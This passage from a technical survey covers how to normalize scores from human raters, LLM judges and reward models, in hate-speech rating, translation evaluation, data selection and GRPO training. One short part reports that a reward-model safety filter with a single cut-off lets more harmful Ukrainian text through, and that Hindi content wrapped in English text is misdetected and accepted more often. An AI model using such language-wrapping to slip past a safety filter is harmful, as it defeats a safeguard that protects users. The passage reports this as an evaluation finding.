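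The human and model scales put the comments in largely the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but they spaced the questions differently. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the human scale so that the question about negative sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The questions about disrespect, insults and attacks were then similarly spaced, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, which indicates that the models needed stronger evidence before they answered yes. It was relatively easier for the models to answer yes when asked whether a comment is hate speech. Either scale could therefore be used to find the most hateful comments, but a cut-off set at the difficulty of the dehumanization question could select different comments on each.

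The steps between answers did not carry over either. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", so each threshold should be higher than the one before. The models' thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but followed no consistent order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. When two thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one for any comment.

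The human scale merges the five answers to each of the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide into two, so the questions themselves are partly at fault. But it also merges the five answers about humiliation into three, although the models used all five in the right order, so the best set of answers for people is not always the best for models. Measuring agreement did not reveal the problem, because the models agreed closely even on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

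Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale, using the 70 comments with the most human ratings. The models' severity varied by question, and 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's general severity. Every model was more likely to rate a comment as hate speech than its other answers predicted, and most were less likely to rate it as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of models rated it as dehumanizing. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both groups rated it as violent, but 75% of people and 11% of models rated it as genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally while applying the general label more broadly.

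When the researchers reversed the order of the questions so that genocide came first, most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four that ranked lowest on an index of general capability: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. Asking each question in a separate call mostly preserved the models' order of severity, but MiniMax M2.5 became 0.63 logits more lenient in its use of the hateful answers.

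The models also treated target groups differently. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference in severity. All nine models found comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their general severity predicted, and most found comments about gay people hateful less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold for hatefulness than expected, and the less capable models had a lower one.

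These differences are measured against human ratings, which may also be biased. If people tend to overlook hostility toward Muslims, a model that treats every group equally will seem too harsh on comments about Muslims. The results are strong evidence that one severity correction per model is not enough, but they do not show whether the models or the people are closer to the right standard.

### One English test for fourteen languages

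Scores are easier to compare across languages than between poems and proofs, because translators can express nearly the same content in two languages and many evaluators share a second language. Licht and colleagues at Meta relied on this when they wanted to know which of their translation systems were good enough to release. A person who scores Hindi translations usually cannot score Georgian ones, but all the evaluators were fluent in English, so they could all score the same set of English sentence pairs.

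Each pair consisted of a machine translation into English and a human translation of the same sentence. The set contained 1,000 pairs, 200 for each score from 1 to 5, chosen because earlier evaluators had agreed on them. For each language pair, the correction was

adjusted score = raw score + (consensus score on the English set − evaluators' average on the English set)

If the consensus average is 3.0 and the evaluators for Hindi give the set an average of 3.2, every Hindi score falls by 0.2. The table shows results for translation into English from some of the 14 languages.

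| Language | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | 4.73 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 |
| Amharic | 2.90 | 2.98 |

The adjustment shrank the gap between the Slovenian and Bulgarian scores from 1.18 points to 0.28, so most of the gap apparently came from the evaluators. With a pass mark of 4, the Bulgarian system would have failed on its raw score and passed on its adjusted score.

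No true scores exist to check these corrections against, so Licht and colleagues compared the averages with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. Correction raised the correlation with BLEU from 0.797 to 0.854 over both directions of translation. BLEU is hard to compare between target languages, but translations into English all use the same English references, and for these the correlation rose from 0.897 to 0.946. Correction also moved Portuguese ahead of Hindi, as expected given its larger training data and its similarity to English.

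Licht and colleagues also considered using human translations as the fixed point, assuming these are equally good in every language. This raised the overall correlation less, to 0.834. They explain that an evaluator's scores for excellent translations reveal little about how harshly that person scores mediocre ones.

A weakness of the English set is that the method assumes evaluators are equally strict at two different tasks, comparing two English sentences and comparing an English sentence with a Hindi one. Evaluators who expect little from translations of their own language might be lenient only on those. Like any constant correction, the shift also works less well near the ends of the scale.

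### Equal errors, unequal scores

*XQ-MEval* (2026) instead makes translations equal in quality by design, then checks whether their automatic scores match. The researchers took professional translations of the same English sentences into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert major errors, such as omissions and mistranslations. Native speakers removed unsuitable cases, and each final translation contained zero to five errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for human evaluation, each major error lowers the score by five points in any language, so translations with the same number of errors should receive the same score.

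The table shows average scores from two automatic metrics, multiplied by 100. Both are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

| Target language | COMET-22, one error | COMET-22, five errors | xCOMET, one error | xCOMET, five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 |
| Chinese | 90.4 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 37.7 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 |

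German translations with three errors averaged 74 on xCOMET, more than Lao translations with one. But COMET-22 scored German lower than Sinhala, so a correction for one metric would make the other metric's scores worse. Adding a constant for each language would not be enough either, because the gap between Sinhala and German on COMET-22 grew from 5 points with one error to 15 with five.

*XQ-MEval* therefore corrects both with a z-score:

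z = (score − μ) / σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are specific to each language and metric. To estimate them, the researchers drew 102 translations at each of the six error levels. Because this gives every language the same mix of errors, subtracting the mean removes the metric's language offset without removing real differences in quality. Ordinary collections of translations don't have the same mix of errors in every language.

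The gains were small but statistically significant. The researchers simulated translation systems with known numbers of errors and ranked them by their average scores across all nine languages. For COMET-22, normalization raised agreement with the correct ranking (Kendall's τ) from 0.89 to 0.93 for systems and from 0.42 to 0.48 for individual translations. Across the seven metrics reported, gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.06. The means and standard deviations came from the same pool of translations as the test, which favors the method. In a small check on real German and Spanish translations, the correlation with human rankings rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

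Inserting errors also makes quality only approximately equal across languages. Leaving out a word can do more damage in one language than in another, even if both omissions count as one major error. But this is hard to accept as the explanation for differences as large as those between German and Lao on xCOMET, and the researchers found a similar pattern in human-scored translations into German and Russian.

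### LLM judges across languages

General-purpose judges also score the same content differently depending on its language. Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark of requests and responses that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, four LLM judges gave the same responses an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Four reward models also tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text). xCOMET's low scores for Lao and Sinhala show the opposite pattern, so no single correction for rare languages will work for every scorer.

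Comparing two responses in the same language doesn't show whether a reward model gives higher scores in one language than in another. On a safety test, one reward model preferred the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with a single cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A safety filter with this cut-off would let more harmful text through in Ukrainian.

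Subtracting an offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in the spread of scores, and part from responses whose scores rise or fall more than others when the language changes. The filter must also identify the language to apply the correction. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. Applying the English cut-off to the mixed texts raised their acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

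Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the answer does not reliably solve this problem. In experiments by Mehrabi and colleagues, it raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points compared with English instructions but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of these shifts.

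Changing the language can also reverse direct comparisons. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) showed four judges the same 419 pairs of responses in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the preferences differed from the English ones. Some of these reversals may be noise, since the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* changed about 14% of their verdicts on identical input. Yin found no general preference for English. When the two responses were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie, and when they did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often.

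## Normalizing scores by rater

An analyst who has only the scores can still try to correct for raters' strictness by using each rater's average score as a measure of it. This correction needs no shared items or extra ratings, but it works only if all the raters received equally good work.

### Three formulas

Let x be a score, m the mean of all scores from the same rater, s their standard deviation, and M the mean over all raters.

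| Method | New score | Differences between raters that it removes | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − m | Mean | Spread |
| Scaling to equal means | x × M / m | Mean | Spread relative to the mean |
| Z-score | (x − m) / s | Mean and spread | Shape of the distribution |

Scaling suits scores that count something, such as errors. If one rater marks twice as many errors as another in the same texts, halving the first rater's counts aligns the two, and a text without errors keeps its 0. Scaling does not align the strict and lenient raters of responses A to D, because their scores differ by a constant. If both score all four responses, scaling turns the lenient rater's 9 for A into 7.7 and the strict rater's 7 into 8.4.

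None of these formulas changes the order of one rater's scores, so they matter only when someone compares or averages scores from different raters. They all assume that every rater received work of the same average quality, because m depends on the work as well as on the rater. Z-scores also assume that quality varied by the same amount in the work each rater received.

### Centering the four responses

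The table shows centering applied to the four responses, first when both raters score all four and then when the strict rater scores A and B and the lenient rater scores C and D.

| Response | True quality | Both score all four: lenient, centered | Both score all four: strict, centered | Split work: raw | Split work: centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +2 | 7 | +0.5 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +1 | 6 | −0.5 |
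| C | 5 | −1 | −1 | 6 | +0.5 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −2 | 5 | −0.5 |

When both raters score everything, their means are 7 and 5, and subtracting each rater's mean completely removes the difference in severity. When each rater scores only one prompt, centering ranks C above B, although B is two points better. It also erases the 3-point difference between the prompts, 1 point of which remained in the raw scores. Z-scores would be +1, −1, +1 and −1, because any two different scores from one rater become +1 and −1, whether they are 9 and 8 or 9 and 1.

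When two raters score no responses in common, comparing raw scores between them is off by the difference in their severity. Centering each rater's scores removes this error but introduces another, equal to the difference in average quality between the two sets of responses. Centering therefore helps only if the quality difference is smaller than the severity difference. In the example, severity differs by 2 points and average quality by 3, so centering makes the comparison worse.

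Random assignment gives raters responses of similar average quality if each rater scores enough of them. Suppose each rater scores n responses, with a standard deviation of 2 points. By chance alone, the difference between two equally severe raters' mean scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4 / n), which is 0.9 points for 10 responses each and 0.2 for 200.

Random assignment is impossible when raters specialize. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected scores from 0 to 100 for translations into African languages, with two evaluators for each language pair. To train an automatic metric, they converted each evaluator's scores to z-scores and then mapped these to a common range from 0 to 1. The raw averages were much lower for Kikuyu and Wolof than for Zulu, but z-scores give every evaluator an average of 0. The conversion was the right correction if the Kikuyu evaluators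 were merely stricter, but it removed a real difference in quality from the training data if the Kikuyu translations were worse. We can't tell which is true from the scores, although either way the conversion does little harm when the metric only has to rank translations into the same language.

### Different raters, same sentences

Machine translation researchers have long normalized scores by rater. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2006, its organizers normalized scores on a five-point scale because raters might use the scale differently. From 2016, raters scored translations from 0 to 100 with a slider, and the organizers calculated each system's average z-score as well as its raw average.

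Raters usually had too few translations in common for anyone to separate their scoring habits from translation quality. In 2022, however, WMT collected calibration sets for six language pairs. Each set had up to 100 sentences that every rater of that pair was supposed to score in addition to their other work. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) used these sets to study how 8 to 17 raters per language pair applied the scale.

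One English–Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some below 25. Z-scores are meant to correct for lenient raters with a narrow range, like this one. But they help only if the raters agree about which translations are better, and this rater's scores had a rank correlation of −0.10 with those of one colleague. The median over all pairs of English–Japanese raters was only 0.25, and the medians for the six language pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.48. Z-scoring cannot raise these correlations, because it doesn't change the order in which a rater ranks the translations.

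Z-scoring also doesn't change the shape of each rater's distribution. Some raters gave mostly very high or very low scores, and others used the whole range. One rater put 98 of 100 scores into three narrow bands (31–34, 66–69 and 98–100) that correspond to marks on the slider. That rater in effect used a scale with a few steps, while others treated the slider as continuous. Knowles and Lo consider both readings of the instructions reasonable.

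The most extreme rater gave all 100 sentences scores between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.8, so a one-point difference becomes a difference of 1.3 in z-scores. For a rater with a standard deviation of 20, the same z-score difference would require 26 points. Knowles and Lo cite earlier work in which one point on the slider was about six pixels wide, so a slight movement of the mouse could change this rater's z-scores a lot.

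WMT sometimes calculated the mean and standard deviation separately for each batch of 100 to 200 sentences. Two equal scores from the same rater could then become different z-scores because one batch contained better translations. The rank correlation between a rater's raw scores and z-scores was usually above 0.9, but it fell as low as 0.76 for some raters.

Knowles and Lo propose taking each rater's mean and standard deviation from the calibration set instead. All raters score the same sentences there, so any differences must come from the raters. The calibration set adds proportionally less work for raters who score many other sentences. It added less than 3% for the typical English–Chinese rater, who scored 3,600 other sentences, but about 12% for English–Japanese. The method also assumes that raters keep the same standard after the calibration set, even if they later see much better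 or worse translations.

### Who scores which system

Giving each rater an even mix of systems became harder when WMT began showing sentences in context. By 2022, raters scored runs of about ten consecutive sentences from the same system. A rater who scores 200 sentences sees only about 20 runs and may never see some of the systems.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how much normalization and the assignment of work matter. They had professional translators mark errors in English–German and English–Chinese translations, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme described in the previous section. Three raters scored every system's translation of each of 181 documents, producing nearly 140,000 sentence-level ratings. The researchers could then draw subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies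 with different designs.

They compared four choices:

- no normalization
- scaling each rater's scores to the same mean
- scaling to the same mean and then multiplying by a factor proportional to the number of errors the rater found
- z-scores

Stable ranking probability is the chance that a repeated study confirms the first one. In simulations, a second study with the same design confirms the first if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first has the same order in the second, whether or not the difference is significant again. If the first study finds 20 significant differences and the second reverses one, the second does not confirm the first. The probability is the share of ordered pairs of simulated studies that pass this test.

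Giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with assigning translations without restriction. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less.

The table shows what z-scores added under three designs.

| Design | English–German | English–Chinese |
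|---|---|---|
| One rater per document for all systems, equal workloads | Small gain, larger in small studies | Modest gain |
| One rater per document for all systems, very unequal workloads | Clear gain, but still less stable than equal workloads | Clear gain, already more stable than equal workloads |
| Unrestricted assignment, equal workloads | Clear gain | Clear gain, up to the level of one rater per document |

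With unrestricted assignment, scaling to equal means helped slightly less than z-scores, and the version that gives more weight to raters who find more errors hardly helped. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the gains are largest in designs they advise against.

A balanced design needs little correction because severity cancels out when each rater scores every system on the same documents. Only dividing by the standard deviation can then change the ranking. Suppose two raters each cover half the documents. The first rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and system X leads system Y by 5 points. The second rater's scores have a standard deviation of 40, and Y leads by 10 points. Y wins by 2.5 points on raw averages, but X wins on z-scores because it leads by half a standard deviation with the first rater, while Y leads by a quarter with the second.

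Such reversals need not be common. In *ELQA* (Behzad, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023), people rated five answers to each of 75 questions about English. For each question, at least two people rated all five answers. The five sources of answers ranked in the same order by raw averages and by z-scores, both for correctness and for how well-formed the answers were.

Riley and colleagues found that equal workloads did not always help. For English–Chinese, studies were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. Pairs of English–Chinese raters agreed closely on the overall ranking of systems (a Kendall's τ of 0.85) but poorly on single documents (0.29). Raters who covered many documents therefore produced nearly the same ranking, but a rater who covered only a few could produce a very different one. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training to reduce such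 disagreements.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, listing the systems alphabetically would give the same order every time. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable method could move the ranking away from the true one. They also tested only rankings, so their results do not show that a z-score of 0.5 means the same quality in two different studies.

### What translation campaigns use now

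*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that professional raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for all but two of the human-evaluated language pairs, marking the errors in each translation and then scoring it from 0 to 100. The organizers used Multidimensional Quality Metrics for the other two pairs. For 2026, WMT chose a new version of ESA, Contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA), in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side (WMT, 2026).

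The new protocol is designed to make raters score more alike, so that nobody has to normalize afterward. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) replaced the continuous slider with steps of five points and described what each range means. For example, a score from 65 to 80 is for a translation that needs only light proofreading. In a small trial with one translation on screen, these and other changes to the guidelines and interface reduced the average difference between two raters' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points. In a larger trial with different raters and systems, showing three translations instead of one reduced it from 20.0 to 17.0.

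Zouhar and colleagues conclude that users can rank systems by plain averages. In their experiment, each rater saw all the translations of a document, spread over several screens, so the raters' severity largely canceled out when comparing systems. The scores were less stable than the ranking of the systems. The average over the ten systems was 72.9 with one translation on screen, 79.7 with two and about 77 with three or four. Plain averages from campaigns with different layouts are therefore not comparable.

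For 2026, WMT also planned to choose dynamically which translations people score, so that people could evaluate nearly all the submitted systems. If this leads some raters to score a larger share of certain systems' translations than other raters do, differences in raters' severity will no longer cancel out.

### Separating raters from their work

When the assignment is uneven, a joint model can estimate the quality of the responses and the severity of the raters together. The simplest version is

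score = quality of the response − severity of the rater + noise

The analyst chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared errors, with average severity set to 0. The many-facet Rasch model applies the same idea in logits.

Suppose the strict rater gives A, B and C scores of 7, 6 and 4, and the lenient rater gives C and D scores of 6 and 5. Both scored C, and the lenient rater's score is 2 points higher, so the model sets the strict rater's severity to +1 and the lenient rater's to −1.

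| Response | True quality | Average raw score | Average centered score | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | +1.33 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | +0.33 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | −0.58 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −0.50 | 4 |

C and D have the same raw average, and centering puts D ahead. The strict rater's mean is high because A and B are good, so centering penalizes C for being rated alongside them. The joint model recovers the true values, but only because this example has no noise.

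To compare systems, the model can give each system a single quality value. Raters then need to have scored some of the same systems, but not necessarily the same translations. This assumes that a system's translations are about equally good in every rater's share of the documents. Bayesian models such as TrueSkill similarly compare systems by estimating a hidden ability for each one. Zouhar and colleagues object that a ranking by hidden ability is harder to interpret than a plain average.

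Raters with few scores need a further adjustment, because a handful of ratings can make an average rater look very strict. Shrinkage moves each estimate of severity toward the average of all raters, and moves it further when there is less evidence:

adjusted severity = estimated severity × n / (n + σ² / τ²)

Here n is the number of ratings the rater has given, σ² is the variance of the noise in one rating, and τ² is the variance of severity between raters. If σ is 2 points and τ is 1 point, σ² / τ² is 4. A rater who appears 2 points too strict then gets a correction of 1 point after four ratings, or 1.9 points after 100.

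The same formula can be used to shrink the correction from centering, but σ² must then include the variation in quality between responses. Shrinkage reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to systematically uneven assignment. If one rater receives only weak work, more ratings from that rater make the analyst more confident in the wrong correction.

### When the harsh rater is right

All these methods treat the average rater as the standard. But a strict rater may have noticed errors that the others missed, as the newer Claude model apparently did in Guo's study of peer review. Riley and colleagues allowed for this in the version that weights raters by the number of errors they find. They hypothesized that the errors experts mark are usually real but that some experts find more than others, so longer lists of errors deserve more trust. The method did little to improve stability. That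 does not refute the hypothesis, because a few careful raters can be right even if studies that rely on them are no easier to repeat. After inspecting the data, however, Riley and colleagues suspected that much of the difference between raters came from harshness, with one rater calling an error major and another calling it minor.

Removing differences in spread can also discard information about raters' expertise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. An expert's scores rise by 1 point for each point of quality, and a novice's rise by 0.3. Both sets of scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

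| Scores used | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.89 |
| Average of both raters' raw scores | 0.88 |
| Average of both raters' z-scores | 0.82 |

The novice's scores have a narrow spread because they hardly vary with quality. Dividing by that small spread magnifies the novice's noise along with the weak signal. But a wide spread can also come from erratic scoring, and then z-scores usefully reduce that rater's influence. The standard deviation alone is not enough to tell whether a rater with a wide spread is an expert or erratic. It helps to have raters score the same response more than once, because an erratic rater will contradict earlier scores.

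Raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Knowles and Lo give the example of a translation that is ideal in one dialect and wrong in another. They warn that selecting raters who agree could remove such differences from the evaluation. Whether that is desirable depends on who will use the translations.

Even a perfect correction for severity makes it harder to set a pass mark. On WMT's slider in 2022, the top mark stood for perfect meaning and grammar, and a mark two thirds of the way up meant that the translation preserved most of the meaning. A z-score of 0 means only that a translation is average for its rater. Adding the overall mean back to centered scores restores familiar numbers, but the meaning of a pass mark then depends on the average severity of the raters who took part.

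## Normalizing scores by prompt or over the whole dataset

The formulas for normalizing by rater also work for prompts. Subtracting a prompt's mean score removes its offset, but also any difference in how well it was answered compared with other prompts. Whether this does harm depends on what the scores are used for.

### Four schemes

Let x be a score, m and s the mean and standard deviation of all scores on the same prompt, and M and S the mean and standard deviation of all scores in the dataset.

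| Scheme | New score | Differences between prompts that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Centering by prompt | x − m | Mean |
| Z-score by prompt | (x − m) / s | Mean and spread |
| Quantile by prompt | Share of the prompt's responses that score x or less | Everything except rank |
| Dataset-wide z-score | (x − M) / S | None |

The next table applies all four to responses A to D, with the lenient rater scoring everything.

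| Response | Prompt | Raw score | Centered by prompt | Z-score by prompt | Quantile by prompt | Dataset-wide z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | 9 | +0.5 | +1 | 1 | +1.26 |
| B | easy | 8 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.63 |
| C | hard | 6 | +0.5 | +1 | 1 | −0.63 |
| D | hard | 5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.26 |

All three prompt-level schemes keep A above B, but they wrongly tie A with C, which is three points worse, and put C ahead of B. The raw scores didn't have these errors because one rater scored all four responses.

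The dataset-wide z-score keeps the correct order because it preserves whatever order the raw scores have, right or wrong. When the raters split the work, B and C tied at 6, and their dataset-wide z-scores still tie, at 0. Any increasing transformation applied to all scores alike also preserves their order, including logarithms, percentages of the range and ranks over the whole dataset. If a poem gets an 8 and an equally good answer about tax gets a 7, the poem still scores higher after any such transformation. Only a correction that treats the two prompts differently can make their scores equal.

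Dataset-wide scaling is still useful for combining reward models. If one model's scores run from −20 to 20 and another's from 0 to 1, the first model mostly determines their sum unless someone rescales them. But rescaling leaves each model's prompt offsets in place. In the earlier example with three reward models, two preferred B, but the median favored A because of these offsets. Centering each model's scores by prompt gives A scores of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and B scores of −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, so the median now favors B.

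### Centering before data selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the downside of prompt centering when a developer filters a dataset. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers kept the top 30%, or 454 responses. They then subtracted an estimate of each prompt's mean score and selected again.

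To estimate each prompt's mean score, they had two small language models write twelve more responses to the prompt and averaged the reward model's scores for only these, so no candidate affected its own baseline. Subtracting the same mean from every score for a prompt left the order of its responses unchanged.

| Reward model | Mean rating of selection, raw scores | Mean rating, centered scores | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added |
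|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| URM | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| Tulu 3 | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| DPA | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

Centering lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the 95% interval for each change lies below zero. Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings would give 3.73. Skywork V2 lost three quarters of its advantage over random selection, and DPA lost about a seventh. The two Skywork models lost the most even though they had learned from pairwise preferences, which do not determine a prompt's offset.

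The losses arose because centering shifted the selection toward prompts with lower-rated responses. Of the 454 selected responses, 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated.

Two other ways of centering also lowered the ratings: using the other rated responses to the same prompt as the baseline, and shrinking the estimated prompt means toward the overall mean. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the mean to subtract, the best fraction was 0 in every case but one, where it was 0.1. Centering lowered the scores of two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

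IFEval uses a program to check whether each response follows instructions such as a word limit, so its results don't depend on human raters, who may share a reward model's preference for certain topics. Centering lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. It also lowered the results for five of the six models on news summaries, which were scored by how much of a reference summary's content they covered. The sixth model, ArmoRM, had a tiny gain that was within the margin of error.

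The researchers also tried to improve on raw scores by separately weighting a prompt's mean and a response's deviation from that mean, but no version was clearly better. A predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so could not distinguish between responses to the same prompt, still selected responses with mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For the two Skywork models, this was better than using only the deviations.

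Selecting better data might not produce a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a small model on data filtered by raw scores and, separately, on data filtered by centered scores. Both versions won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original model. Since neither improved measurably, this experiment could hardly have shown which filter was better.

### Training a reward model on prompt means

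If prompt means help with selection, developers can train reward models to predict them accurately. When a model learns from ratings, part of its error on each prompt comes from the gap between its mean score and the mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model. The first learned from the correct mean ratings, the second from means shuffled among prompts, and the third without the part of the error that comes from the means. All three learned from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each and were tested on 1,123 other prompts. The results are averages over five training runs.

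| Training | 1.7 billion parameters: mean rating of top 30% | 1.7 billion: same-prompt pairs in correct order | 0.6 billion: mean rating of top 30% | 0.6 billion: same-prompt pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled means | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| No means | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Using the correct means improved selection by about 0.1 points at both sizes and in all five runs. The version without means ordered responses to the same prompt best, so a developer relying on the usual pairwise accuracy test would have chosen a worse model for filtering.

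Correct means also helped when the models learned from pairs of responses in HelpSteer2. The larger model's selections from HelpSteer were then 0.06 to 0.08 points better than with no means or shuffled ones, and 0.18 points better than with standard Bradley-Terry training. The means can help even though hardly any of the variance in HelpSteer2's ratings is between prompts, because a pair's mean rating shows whether the two responses were good or bad, which a preference between them does not.

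### More variation than in human ratings

Reward models' scores differ more between prompts than human ratings do. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variance in the scores of 18 reward models and open judges, compared with 26% of the variance in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, the share is 34% to 64% for the six main models and about zero for human ratings.

Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the gap on HelpSteer. Only one person rated each response, and such noise mostly adds to the variance within prompts. Adjusting for the noise raises the human share from 26% to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable a single rating is. No adjustment of this kind can close the gap on HelpSteer2, where the human share is near zero before adjustment.

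Some of the extra variation looks like a prompt offset. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length, all 17 models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings did not clearly differ by prompt length.

Other parts of the variation are informative. Across HelpSteer prompts, the six main models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15, although the scores still varied substantially between the original prompts. The models therefore need the original prompt to identify which sets of responses are good. Subtracting the prompt mean removes this information along with the offset, and no known method removes only the offset from these scores.

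### One threshold for two datasets

A developer may want to reuse a cut-off from one dataset on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the raw-score cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, depending on the model and on which half they had used to set it. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% of the responses for five of the six models and 32% to 33% for the sixth.

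Computing z-scores separately for each dataset would return the share kept to roughly 30%, but this may not be an improvement. Across the five models, the responses kept from HelpSteer2 had mean human ratings of 3.19 to 3.37, about the same as those kept from the original half of HelpSteer (3.17 to 3.38). HelpSteer2 may contain more good responses, in which case separate z-scores would discard many of them. However, the share of kept responses with ratings below 2 was 2 to 8 percentage points higher on HelpSteer2. The comparison is also rough, because different people rated the two datasets under different rules.

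### Centering in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is meant to improve a model's answers to each prompt. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a reward model's score. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses a z-score by prompt as the advantage:

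advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is all the sampled answers to one prompt. Losing the difference in quality between prompts does no harm here, because the model cannot choose which question to answer. Its answer only needs to be compared with other answers to the same question.

Subtracting the mean reward does not change what the model learns on average, except for the size of the steps. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. If every answer's reward includes the same extra amount, that amount has no effect on average and only adds noise, which subtracting the mean reduces.

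Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this argument fails if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose a developer samples two answers of equal quality and gives both a bonus for being different from each other. Both rewards and the group mean rise by the same amount, so the bonus cancels out of the advantages. In a group of K answers, a bonus for differences between pairs keeps only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is 1/3 for four answers and 3/7 for eight.

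Gao and colleagues trained a model to match the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions, sampling two answers per question. When they subtracted the group's mean reward, the model collapsed onto the majority answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. The error fell to 0.08 when they instead credited each answer for its effect on the whole group's reward.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

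Dividing by the group's standard deviation, unlike subtracting the mean, changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers with rewards of 1 or 0.

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Correct / wrong answer, with division | Correct / wrong answer, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
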